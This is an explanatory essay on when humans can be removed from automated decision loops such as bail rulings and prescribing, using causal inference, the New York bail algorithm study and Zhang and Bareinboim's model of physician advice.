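# Whether humans can be removed from automated decisions, and what causal inference can guarantee

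## Decision loops and the causal terms needed to judge them

An automated decision system is software that turns recorded facts about a person into a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Courts use such systems to help decide who waits for trial at home, hospitals to help decide whom to treat, and lenders and employers to sort applications. In most of these settings, a human still has some part in the decision. Whether that human can be removed depends on what they contribute. Causal inference, the study of what would happen under a different choice, provides the terms for working that out.

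In a bail decision, a US judge decides how a defendant will await trial after an arrest. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) describes the judge's choice between releasing the defendant on a promise to return and setting money bail. Many defendants stay in jail because they cannot pay bail. The judge must weigh the risk of a missed court date against the burden on someone whom the law presumes innocent. Judges often have a risk score to consider as well. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in a jurisdiction that uses such scores.

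*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an invented example of a treatment decision. A physician sees the same patient regularly. At each visit she measures whether the patient's level of corticosteroids (a type of hormone) is high or low, then gives or withholds a drug. She also notices the patient's mood and whether the patient is poor, both of which affect the patient's health and what she prescribes. The hospital wants to automate the decision, but for privacy reasons the software will receive only the hormone level.

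The hospital is planning a system that acts alone, meaning its choices take effect without any human judgement on the case. The court's system does not act alone, because the judge still rules. Many other arrangements are possible between these two.

### Four jobs a person can have

What lies between is usually called "human in the loop", a term that covers too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three separate traditions: aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack; and machine learning, where people's responses become training data. The loop was once a literal circuit. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes an early engineering drawing of a machine's control circuit, extended to run through a human operator. It points out that a decision about a person has no such circuit, because the result does not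 routinely flow back to the source of the information.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the spatial description of the loop with a causal question: would a decision still be made if the person did nothing? This question and that of who has the authority to decide together distinguish four roles fairly clearly.

**Deciding with advice.** A judge who consults a risk score makes the decision herself, and the court could keep ruling without the software. For this reason, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, prefer to say that the AI is in the human's loop. When the judge departs from the recommendation, that is an override. Removing her eliminates all overrides and hands the decision to a system that has never made it. Someone must also choose the score above which defendants are jailed, a judgment she used to make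 case by case.

**Approving each output.** The system drafts a decision, which takes effect only after a person signs it. Baum and Laux call this a gate. Without the approver, every draft takes effect, so outcomes change only in the cases the approver would have refused or altered, and in none if the approver signs every draft unchanged.

**Monitoring with power to stop.** The system's decisions take effect by default, and a person can step in to stop them. Baum and Laux insist that this differs in kind from approval, and they seem right, although a well-known scale of automation places the two on neighbouring steps. On one step the computer acts if the human approves, and on the other it acts unless the human vetoes in time. If the approver falls asleep, no decisions take effect, but if the monitor falls asleep, they all do. Removing a monitor therefore changes nothing when no intervention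 is needed, but it removes whatever protection the monitor provided when something goes wrong.

**Supplying information to a system that decides.** The hospital could keep its physician and ask her at each visit what she would prescribe if the decision were hers. The system would use this intended choice, which statisticians call the natural treatment value, as an input alongside the hormone level, and then choose the prescription itself. Removing her would not transfer any authority, since she had none, but it could change the decision for any patient, because her intended choice contains some information about the mood and poverty that the system never receives. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best rule using her intended choice never does worse on average than the best rule without it.

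One person can hold several of these roles at once. Baum and Laux describe a car whose driver must confirm each lane change, may overrule the route, and cannot intervene in an emergency stop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes humans "over the loop", who set objectives and review totals. They may matter a lot, but they don't judge individual cases, so a system overseen only by them still decides each case alone.

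### Worse, less fair, or nobody to answer

Suppose the court does remove the judge. Three different complaints might follow, and people often run them together.

One is that decisions get worse, so that more defendants miss court or more sit in jail who would have come back. Even this requires first deciding which mistakes matter. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses lending to show why. The lender loses money when a borrower defaults, while refusing someone who would have repaid mostly harms the applicant. Until somebody decides how bad one error is relative to the other, "better decisions" has no definite meaning.

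Another complaint is that decisions get less fair, in that some groups bear more of the errors. This can happen even when overall results improve. A court could cut missed appearances overall while jailing more people from one neighbourhood who would have turned up. Fairness can also require both exceptions and consistency. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) mentions a system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, and a patient whose religion forbids them. A physician who knows this can adjust the estimate. But if people adjust everything, they lose one of the software's attractions, which is that it treats like cases alike.

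The remaining complaint is that nobody gives reasons for the decision, takes the blame for it or can lose their job over it. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a legislator might want a human involved, and correcting the machine's errors and biases is only one of them. Others are to justify a decision to the person it affects, respect that person's dignity, have somebody to hold liable, slow the process down, and preserve jobs. A regulator might want a human involved for any of these reasons, even if that made decisions somewhat less accurate.

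Complaints about accountability can be separate from complaints about quality and fairness. If a human approver signs everything, removing her leaves the decisions as good and as fair as before, and only takes her name off the form. People disagree about whether having her name there was worth anything, and comparing outcomes won't settle that. Causal inference can help a lot with judging quality, somewhat with judging fairness, and very little with deciding who should answer for the decisions.

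### The outcome under the other choice

To say that a different decision would have been better is to compare the results of two decisions, which statisticians call potential outcomes. If *d* = 0 stands for release and *d* = 1 for detention, then *Y*(0) records whether a defendant would miss court if released, and *Y*(1) whether she would miss court if detained. We can observe only the outcome that follows the actual ruling. The average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) over all defendants is the average treatment effect, which is the difference in the rate of missed court dates between detaining everyone and detaining no one.

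Writing the outcome as *Y*(0) assumes that it depends only on the decision, not on whether a judge or a machine made it or on what happened to other defendants. This matters for automation because the assumption fails if a defendant would return to court after a judge released him face to face, but not after a computer released him.

How far can past records stand in for the missing half? Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe an imaginary clinic small enough to work through by hand. There are two treatments, A and B, and age alone determines who gets well. On A the youngest 40% of patients recover. On B it is a smaller share; the paper leaves the gap open, and 20% keeps the sums round. So A is better for some patients and worse for none. The physicians, however, give A only to the oldest fifth and B to everybody else. With 100 patients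 this is the result:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received it | 20 | 80 |
| Of those, recovered | 0 | 20 |
| Recovery rate in the records | 0% | 25% |
| Recovery rate if all 100 received it | 40% | 20% |

An analyst who had these records without the patients' ages would choose B and lose half the recoveries that A could have produced. The records are accurate, but they are observations of how patients fared on each treatment when physicians chose who received it. The bottom row gives the result of an intervention, in which someone assigns the treatment regardless of what the physicians would have done.

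Age is responsible for this. It is an unobserved confounder, meaning a factor missing from the data that affects both the human's choice and the outcome. In the bail case, Liu and colleagues suggest that the confounder is the judge's reading of a defendant's demeanour. In Zhang and Bareinboim's hospital example, the confounders are mood and poverty. A confounder that the human uses and the system lacks is also side information. It may make the physician worth keeping, but it also makes her past decisions hard to learn from. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns treatments by chance, regardless of the patient's characteristics. Without a trial, the analyst has to assume that the records contain everything relevant that the physicians used, and that patients of every recorded type sometimes got each treatment.

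The clinic is an example of a structural causal model, which has four parts:

- hidden background factors (here, age);
- the variables inside the model (treatment and recovery);
- an equation for each variable, saying how it comes about from the others and from the hidden factors;
- a probability distribution over the hidden factors.

This is useful because it gives interventions an exact meaning. Intervening on treatment means replacing its equation with a new one and leaving the equation for recovery unchanged. Automating the clinic is such an intervention, since it replaces the physicians' equation with the system's rule.

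Such a rule is a policy, a map from what the decision-maker observes about a case to an action. Its policy value is the average outcome if the policy were applied to everyone. In the clinic, "Always give A" has a value of 0.40, and the physicians' own practice has a value of 0.20. A policy can use only the information its decision-maker receives. The hospital's software gets one fact with two possible values, so it could follow four fixed rules. The physician has three such facts, which make eight kinds of patient and 256 possible rules. The best of her 256 rules is at least as good as the best of the software's four, but she may not follow a good one.

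The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, and the clinic supplies one of each.

- **What is seen.** What share of the patients who received B recovered? A quarter, and the records are enough to say so.
- **What happens if we act.** What share would recover if everyone received B? A fifth. Finding that out takes a trial, or assumptions strong enough to replace one.
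- **What would have happened otherwise.** Of the 60 patients who received B and stayed ill, how many would have recovered on A? Twenty, those between the 20th and 40th percentiles of age. The sum is possible only because the model's equations are known. Even a perfect trial of A against B would not in general yield this number, since no patient takes both.

Questions about intended choices also belong to the top level. For example, "How would A have worked for the patients to whom the physician was about to give B?" involves both the treatment the physician intended to give and the outcome of a different one.

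### The outcomes nobody sees

The clinic recorded a result for every patient, but bail records are less complete. A court learns whether a defendant returns only if the judge releases him, so nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty, in which past decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

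When the software and the human disagree, the outcome is missing only if the software is more lenient. D'Amour ran into this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. Where the software was stricter than the loan officer, he could look up whether the borrower had repaid. Where it was more lenient, there had been no loan, so there was no repayment to look up. The same is true of bail. If a system would jail someone whom the judge released, the file shows whether he came back to court. If it would release someone whom the judge jailed, the file can't show whether he would have come back, and every benefit of jailing fewer people comes from cases like these.

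The jailed defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, because judges selected them partly for reasons that no one recorded. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) explains that a model trained on released defendants therefore estimates only how people behave given that a human has already made a favourable prediction about them. For some defendants, the records may contain no comparable person who was released. In New Hampshire, for example, a person charged with murder may be ineligible for release.

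*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that all methods for filling in the missing outcomes depend on assumptions that nobody can verify. A quantity is identified when an analyst can compute it from the kind of data available under stated assumptions. The value of a more lenient bail policy is often not identified, in which case the records give only bounds, a range of values compatible with the data.

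### Four views

Disagreement about whether the human can go comes down to four positions.

- Let the system decide alone wherever its decisions turn out better than people's.
- Keep people for what they know, because they notice things about a case that the system never receives.
- Keep a person who answers for the decision, because someone must give reasons and take responsibility even if the machine is more accurate.
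- Treat a human reviewer as no safeguard by itself, because a person with the power to correct a system may still fail to correct it.

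## The case for letting the system decide alone

Almost everyone who favors letting the system decide alone limits the claim to decisions where the same question comes up thousands of times and somebody can later check who was right. They argue that a formula does at least as well as an expert on such questions and treats the same case the same way every time. In their view, having the expert check the formula adds time and may well make the decisions worse.

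The evidence for letting a system decide alone predates the computer. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to find out which facts about a prisoner predicted trouble after release. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, recounts how Burgess picked 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each 0 or 1, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

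Burgess then compared his sums with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men who had come before the board. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, and the sum was right 86% of the time. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the sum. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the sum produced a prediction for every man.

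The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered this and about a dozen similar studies into a book in 1954 to compare two ways of combining facts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as human judgement based on informal contemplation, and the mechanical method as a formal procedure, such as an equation. Meehl's comparison required that both methods use the same information and that the question have a short list of possible answers. He held that the formula would never do worse under those conditions, but he thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

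Later reviews mostly support Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 comparisons in 2000 and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. By Recht's account, the formula was clearly better in 46% of them, the two were within about five percentage points of each other in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in under 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 52%, 38% and 10%. Nearly half of the larger set were close to ties, a weaker result than Meehl's admirers sometimes suggest, but a tie is enough for someone who wants to remove the expert, because the formula costs less.

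### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that the formula wins almost by definition once everybody agrees to score predictions by their average. Take all the people with the same recorded facts, and let *q* be the share of them who go on to reoffend. A forecaster who sees only those facts has to give the whole group the same probability, *p*. Suppose the penalty for each person is the squared distance between *p* and what happened (1 for reoffending, 0 for not). The average penalty in the group is then

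*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best possible forecast is simply the group's rate of reoffending. With a different penalty the best answer may change, but it still depends only on *q* and the penalty. Nobody knows *q* in advance, so the practical method is to count past cases and assume that the future will resemble them.

An expert can be less accurate than a fixed rule because the expert's predictions vary between people whose records look the same. Suppose three in ten people of a certain type reoffend, and nothing on file shows which ones will. A rule that always predicts "won't reoffend" is right seven times in ten. An expert who knows the rate might pick three of the ten as reoffenders on a hunch. If the hunches are no better than chance, the expert will be right 5.8 times in ten on average.

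The case therefore depends on whether human overrides carry information. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but this week has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will make a better prediction than a statistical table that leaves it out. Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things, but replied that we can check how often a clinician is right when he says "this one is different". If he does worse than the table in those cases, Meehl argued, we should ignore his overrides.

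This is a good reply, but it concedes that comparing people and formulas on the same facts can't show whether to remove a person who has extra ones. Recht, who accepts Meehl's result, also warns that formulas become less accurate as populations change, and that medical risk scores often stay in use for decades after they stop working well. Meehl himself wanted to keep clinicians but have them hand over the part of the job that a table could do.

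### Judges who disagree with themselves

Psychologists call unwanted variation in judgement "noise", and it is common in courts. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes several examples. Judges in Louisiana give sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team loses a game it was expected to win, and the effect is larger among judges who studied there. Immigration judges are 7% less likely to rule for the applicant when it is ten degrees hotter outside. In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and what happened was about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

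Judges also differ from one another, by much more than a football result can explain. Defendants in New York come before whichever judge is on duty, and the most lenient fifth of judges release over 20 percentage points more of them than the strictest fifth. Some of that gap may reflect honest disagreement about how much risk is tolerable, but it is still hard to justify to a defendant.

A formula has none of this variation, but it will repeat a mistake in every case of the same kind. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe algorithms in criminal justice that were no more accurate than the judges, and some that did harm. They blame poor construction, and argue that a bad algorithm is easier to diagnose and repair than a bad habit of mind. This seems right, provided that somebody is looking for the fault.

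### The New York bail study

The founding evidence for the modern version of this view is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), by the economists and computer scientists Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. It uses records of arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. In 758,027 of these cases, a judge had decided whether the defendant would wait for trial at home. Judges released 73.6% of these defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only that risk, so the prediction task was unusually narrow. The paper uses the word "crime" for missed court dates in the New York data, so its headline crime figures for the city refer to missed court dates.

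The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final test, trained an algorithm on four-fifths of the rest and evaluated it on the remaining fifth. The algorithm was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of those before it. It used the current charge, the criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and age, but not race. It estimated each defendant's probability of missing court, but could learn only from defendants who had been released.

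The judges and the algorithm disagreed most about the riskiest people. Of the 1% whom the algorithm ranked riskiest, judges released 48.5%, and those they released missed court 56.3% of the time. The judges may have underestimated the risk, but they might also have recognized it and thought jail too harsh.

To tell a mistaken ranking from a tolerant one, Kleinberg and colleagues used the differences in leniency between judges. With the numbers rounded to 100 defendants each, the method works like this:

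1. Within a given courthouse, month and day of the week, chance largely decides which judge a defendant gets. Lenient and stricter judges therefore see much the same mix of people.
2. The most lenient fifth of judges release about 83 of their 100 defendants, and the court learns how all 83 behave. The next fifth release about 76.
3. The analyst leaves the lenient judges' other 17 defendants in jail, so their missing outcomes never matter.
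4. The algorithm picks the seven riskiest of the 83 and jails them on paper. The analyst subtracts whatever court dates those seven missed.
5. That leaves 76 people, all of whom a judge really did release and all of whom have a recorded outcome. The analyst compares them with the 76 whom the stricter judges released.

This method, called contraction, avoids the selective labels problem because it only moves people from release into jail.

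The stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. The algorithm could have matched that reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more, or cut missed dates by 32.9% by jailing the full 13.0 points more. The stricter judges took their extra detainees from across the range of risk, jailing many low-risk defendants while freeing riskier ones.

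Contraction would overstate the algorithm's performance if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger that isn't in the records, because some of the apparent gain would come from the judges' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by training a model only on defendants whom lenient judges had released, then applying it to those whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges were better at spotting hidden danger, the model would have underestimated the risk in the second group, but its predictions were about right.

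Even so, contraction measures a lenient judge followed by an algorithm, not an algorithm alone. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore ran a bolder simulation, in which the algorithm ranks every defendant by risk and releases the safest, including some whom judges had jailed. They assumed that those defendants would have had the same outcomes as released defendants with similar records. The journal version, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), estimates 24.7% fewer missed court dates with no more people in jail, or 41.9% less jailing with no more missed dates.

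These figures depend on the filled-in outcomes. If judges jail young men with gang tattoos, for instance, and the tattoos are not in the data, the young men they released are a poor guide to those they jailed. The working paper therefore tests a worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court if released. The algorithm still kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed court dates and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing. Most of the reduction in missed dates comes from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are on record.

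### Noise that judges took for information

Judges see the defendant's face, clothes and manner, which should have given them an advantage over the algorithm, but they did worse. To find out why, the researchers trained a second model to predict the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behavior. Its predictions reflect how judges usually respond to the recorded facts, without any information about the individual courtroom. If the unrecorded details help judges, the real judges should do better than this model.

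They did not. The table gives the results for the second most lenient fifth of judges, starting each time from the defendants whom the most lenient fifth released.

| Who picks the extra people to jail | Extra jailing needed to cut missed dates by 9.9% | Cut in missed dates from jailing 6.6 points more |
|---|---|---|
| The judges themselves | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| The model of the judges' habits | 4.7 points | 13.4% |
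| The risk algorithm | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

Kleinberg and colleagues also built models of single judges, each from that judge's own cases, and these too did better than real judges. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from averaging many judges, though a crowd is often wiser than its members. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had described the same effect in graduate admissions in 1971. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that when judges depart from their own habits, they are mostly responding to noise that they treat as signal.

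This comes close to the count Meehl asked for. The humans had extra information, and on average it made their decisions worse. It may still help some judges, or help in some kinds of case.

Judges may pursue aims that the algorithm doesn't score, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. They checked several such aims and found that rearrests for violent crime also fell under the algorithm, and that it could hold the racial make-up of the jail constant with almost no additional missed court dates. But they had no data on defendants' jobs or families, which a judge might weigh out of mercy. They would not extend the argument to sentencing, where remorse and retribution matter but nobody records them.

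The gains are also simulated. They assume that judges comply fully with the algorithm, and no defendant in the study was released on its recommendation. The study is the best-known evidence for letting the system decide alone, but the researchers expected it to advise. They write in a footnote that the figures "are not meant to suggest a policy in which algorithms actually make these decisions".

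In a second dataset, of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, the gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime (here including rearrests) or 24.5% less jailing. Both sets of records are now old, and trials have since tested bail recommendations on working judges. The systems have also changed. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* cites a 2026 study in *Nature* in which an autonomous diagnostic system was right in 87.8% of 311 cases and physicians in 78.1%. The cases used simulated health records, so this was again the kind of comparison Meehl made.

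### What a second look costs

Even an accurate reviewer takes time. American police make over 10 million arrests a year, and each bail hearing takes up a judge's time. A bank can't consult anybody when it has to accept or refuse a card payment while the customer stands at the till. For decisions like that, the realistic alternatives to a system acting alone are a cruder system or no check.

Where people can review a system's decisions, their review may or may not make those decisions more accurate. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with online participants who judged whether statements were true. An AI system gave each statement a calibrated probability of being true, meaning that 95% of the statements it rated 95% likely were in fact true. Accepting the system's verdict on those statements is therefore right 95% of the time. If people who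 see the rating are right less often than that, asking them makes the decisions less accurate.

That is what happened when the system was confident. People gave its rating too little weight, mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement. But they did help with the uncertain cases. With GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, the best arrangement automated the confident cases and sent the rest to people, and it beat full automation. Showing those people the system's rating barely improved the results.

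In their August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, and found that the best mix of people and AI was now only negligibly better than full automation. This is probably the most direct recent support for letting the system decide alone, but it is an estimate that combines the new model's ratings with the earlier participants' performance. Those participants were also untrained, and experienced fact-checkers might have stayed useful for longer as models improved.

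*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect this. If a doctor and a system have both read the same blood test, and the doctor takes the system's agreement as independent confirmation, she counts the test twice. The paper proves that when people make this mistake, there is a level of AI capability above which the system alone beats both the unaided human and the human with AI advice. Where the two rely on largely the same information, that level is no higher than the human's own ability. But if people combined their own information with the system's advice perfectly, they would always add something, and full automation would never be best. The case for removing the doctor therefore depends on how badly people combine information, which should be measured in each setting.

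Full automation is not always the cheapest option. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models a worker who resolves the uncertainty the system leaves. In this model, a more accurate system cuts the hours of human work in proportion, and keeping a little of that work can be more attractive than paying for a system that needs none.

### Conditions for letting go

Recent proposals for full automation tend to be conditional and limited to a narrow class of cases. In radiology, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol suggest that AI could handle some scans entirely, for example by clearing normal results and passing only abnormal ones to a radiologist. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they first want pilot programmes in real clinics, with openly shared results and a new route for certifying such systems. On current evidence, they reject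 automating the whole specialty. The European Union has cleared a tool that reads chest X-rays autonomously, Medical Brief reports, while in the United States a licensed physician must still approve the findings.

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, would use a task's risk and complexity to decide whether AI should act alone, assist a person or argue against them. For medicine, Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, think the important distinction is whether a system can act without a clinician authorising that particular case. Before a system is allowed to do so, they want a written record of what it may do and under which conditions, evidence from the place where it will work, and a way to suspend it when those conditions fail. They add that a hospital may reasonably never allow it.

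Utah is introducing automated prescription renewals in stages. Doctronic, a company, runs a system there that proposes renewals of prescriptions a doctor has already written. It may not start a treatment or change a dose, and for now a doctor must approve every renewal. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) gives early figures. The system proposed renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those proposals. In the remaining cases it asked for more information, and doctors thought it too cautious in 31% of them. Out of 1,000 requests, that makes about 65 renewals that a doctor would not have approved as they stood, and about 87 needless delays. The figures record doctors' opinions rather than health outcomes, so they don't show whether those 65 renewals would have harmed patients.

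Another company, Nolla Health, has permission to issue first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* quotes the company's founder calling it an "end-to-end AI doctor". The article says the company's agreement with the state requires two physicians to approve every prescription during an initial four-week stage covering at least 100 patients. This is followed by review after prescriptions are issued, and then by monthly checks.

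A rare dangerous reaction could easily fail to appear among a hundred patients. How much checking is enough depends partly on how much one wants to automate. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) works out how many expert evaluations are sufficient to reach a chosen rate of automation while preserving the quality of the output. Its main result is that an organisation with a modest target need not find or certify the best possible rule, so it may need far fewer evaluations. Experts still have to complete those evaluations before the organisation removes them from individual decisions.

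## The case for keeping people as a source of information

Meehl's answer to the broken-leg problem was to check how often such extra knowledge helps. Zhang and Bareinboim studied the same question mathematically in 2022, using the example of the hospital that wants to automate a physician's prescriptions. They argue that the hospital may still need the physician after its system has learned all it can about the drug, even if her prescriptions are worse than ones chosen by coin toss.

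### One visit to the clinic

The system has no data on the patient's mood or wealth, but it has the exact chance of a good result from each treatment at each hormone level, and the exact chance that each treatment will leave the level high or low at the next visit. Because these chances are exact, more data of the same kind would not improve the system.

Mood and wealth behave like two fair coins in this model, so the four combinations are equally common. When the hormone level is low, these are the chances that the patient scores as healthy:

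| Patient | Physician's choice | Healthy without the drug | Healthy with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mood, wealthy | No drug | 20% | 90% |
| Good mood, poor | Drug | 90% | 20% |
| Bad mood, wealthy | Drug | 80% | 30% |
| Bad mood, poor | No drug | 30% | 80% |

The system succeeds in (20 + 90 + 80 + 30) / 4 = 55% of cases if it never gives the drug, and also in 55% if it always does. The hormone level gives it no reason to prefer either treatment on this visit.

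The physician notices the right things about her patients but picks the worse treatment in every row, so she succeeds in only 25% of cases.

Now suppose she tells the system what she intends to do. If she intends to withhold the drug, the patient is in the first or last row, where the drug succeeds 90% or 80% of the time. If she intends to give it, the patient is in a middle row, where withholding it succeeds 90% or 80% of the time. The system succeeds in 85% of cases if it always does the opposite of what she intends.

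When the hormone level is high, the physician reverses her habits but still chooses the wrong treatment for every kind of patient. Giving everyone the same treatment then succeeds 45% of the time, whichever treatment it is. Her choices succeed 15% of the time, and doing the opposite succeeds 75% of the time.

We can write the value of her advice as a formula. Let *s* be the hormone level, *i* her intended choice and *Y*(*x*) the result of treatment *x*. Her advice is worth

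average over *i* of { max over *x* of E[*Y*(*x*) | *s*, *i*] } − max over *x* of E[*Y*(*x*) | *s*]

where E means the average result among patients of the kind described after the bar. The first term is what the system achieves if it picks the best treatment after hearing her choice, and the second is what it achieves if it has to pick without hearing it. At a low hormone level this is 0.85 − 0.55, and at a high level 0.75 − 0.45, so each consultation adds 0.30 to the chance of a good result.

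### Many visits

Treatment also changes the next hormone level, so the best choice today might lead to poor results later. To allow for this, Zhang and Bareinboim simulated long courses of treatment in which each visit counts 1% less than the one before.

| Who decides | Success, low hormone | Success, high hormone | Long-run reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | 25% | 15% | 4,650 |
| A random choice | 55% | 45% | 12,150 |
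| The system alone | 55% | 45% | 12,160 |
| The system, using the physician's choice | 85% | 75% | 19,650 |

*Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*, an earlier paper by Zhang and Bareinboim about the same clinic, reported totals over 250 simulated courses of treatment. If the 2022 totals use that scale, a perfect score would be about 25,000, and the system would get about 49% of the maximum alone and about 79% with advice. Those percentages fit the success rates in the table.

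The system alone hardly beats a random choice because it can do little to improve its success rate. It can try to keep hormone levels low, but that adds at most ten percentage points. Even if it kept every patient's level low permanently, it would succeed at only 55% of visits.

Zhang and Bareinboim also tried a version of the system that uses the patient's whole recorded history. It did no better, because the model draws mood and wealth afresh at every visit, so earlier visits give no information about their current values. This assumption favors the argument for keeping the physician. A real patient who is poor in March is probably still poor in April, so a system could infer something about her circumstances from how she responded to earlier treatments and might then need the physician less.

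Consulting the physician still helped when the system had to learn how the clinic worked by trial and error. The system averaged about 79 points per course of treatment when it used her choice and 50 when it did not. Learning such a rule from real data is a separate problem.

### When advice helps and when it cannot

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that giving a system the human's intended choice never lowers the best result it can achieve. This holds for any setting their framework can describe, including those with many visits and hidden factors that persist.

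In the clinic, two hormone levels and two possible intentions make four kinds of case, so a system that uses the physician's intention has sixteen fixed rules to choose from for a single visit. Four of them ignore her intention, and these are the same four rules the system had without it. Another always does what she intends. The best of the sixteen therefore can't do worse than the best rule that ignores her intention, or worse than she does.

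The other result gives a condition for removing the physician without losing performance. If the human's choice depends only on things the system also receives, the two best rules have equal value. Suppose the physician prescribed from the hormone level alone, perhaps wavering now and then. The system could imitate her by reading the hormone level, applying her habits and choosing at random where she would waver. Like her real choice, the imitation would carry no information about the patient's mood, so the hospital could achieve as much by consulting it as by consulting her. *Characterizing the Limits of Autonomous Systems* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) concludes that a hospital in this position could, at least in principle, automate fully and perform just as well.

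In one common arrangement, a reviewer reads the same file as the software. If she has no other information, her opinion cannot improve the decisions of the best possible system. Real systems fall short of that, so she might still catch their mistakes, but that is a separate reason for keeping her.

The condition is sufficient for safe removal but not necessary. There are at least two ways a hospital could lose nothing by removing a physician whose choices depend on something hidden.

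An unobserved factor that influences a person's decision may have no bearing on the case. Louisiana judges gave longer sentences after a football defeat, and although no sentencing software would receive their mood as an input, it was not evidence about the defendant. Bareinboim and colleagues allow for this in their 2026 restatement, where they say that the two best rules have equal value whenever no unobserved confounder affects both the choice and the outcome.

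Advice is useful only if it changes which treatment is best for some patients, so even the presence of a confounder may not be enough. Suppose 90% of cheerful patients and 60% of gloomy ones recover with a drug, while 50% and 20% recover without it. If a physician prescribes according to mood, her choice would reveal the patient's mood and so improve forecasts of recovery. But the drug is the better choice for both groups, so the system would give it to everybody with or without her advice.

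The 2022 paper overstates the case for human advice. It calls advice "indispensable" whenever it contains some information about hidden conditions, and its summary table marks full autonomy as unachievable in every setting where hidden factors may influence the human. The theorems show only that advice never lowers the best achievable result and that it is useless under one stated condition. They don't establish how often advice helps when that condition doesn't hold. The 2018 paper more cautiously concludes that human input "should generally be considered" because hidden factors almost always influence people. That assumption about people is plausible, but whether their hidden knowledge is useful needs testing.

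### Advice on a budget

If the system consults a physician at every visit, the hospital saves none of her time. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore consider a system that can ask for advice at only some visits. The hospital limits how often it can ask, for example to 10% of visits, with earlier visits counting for more. At each visit, the system decides whether to ask. If it asks, it uses her choice, and if not, it relies on the hormone level.

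The system has to decide whether to ask a person before it hears her answer, which makes the best rule much harder to compute when there is a budget. Without a budget, the problem is a linear program, a standard type of calculation that computers solve quickly. With one, the calculation needs extra conditions to stop the system from acting on advice it hasn't asked for. These conditions turn it into a harder kind of problem, for which several methods exist.

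In the simulations, advice limited to 10% raised the long-run reward from 12,160 to about 13,020. The reward reached 15,580 with a 50% limit and 18,740 with a 90% limit, compared with 19,650 for unlimited advice. The 10% limit therefore produced about 11% of the gain from unlimited advice, and the 50% limit produced about 46%.

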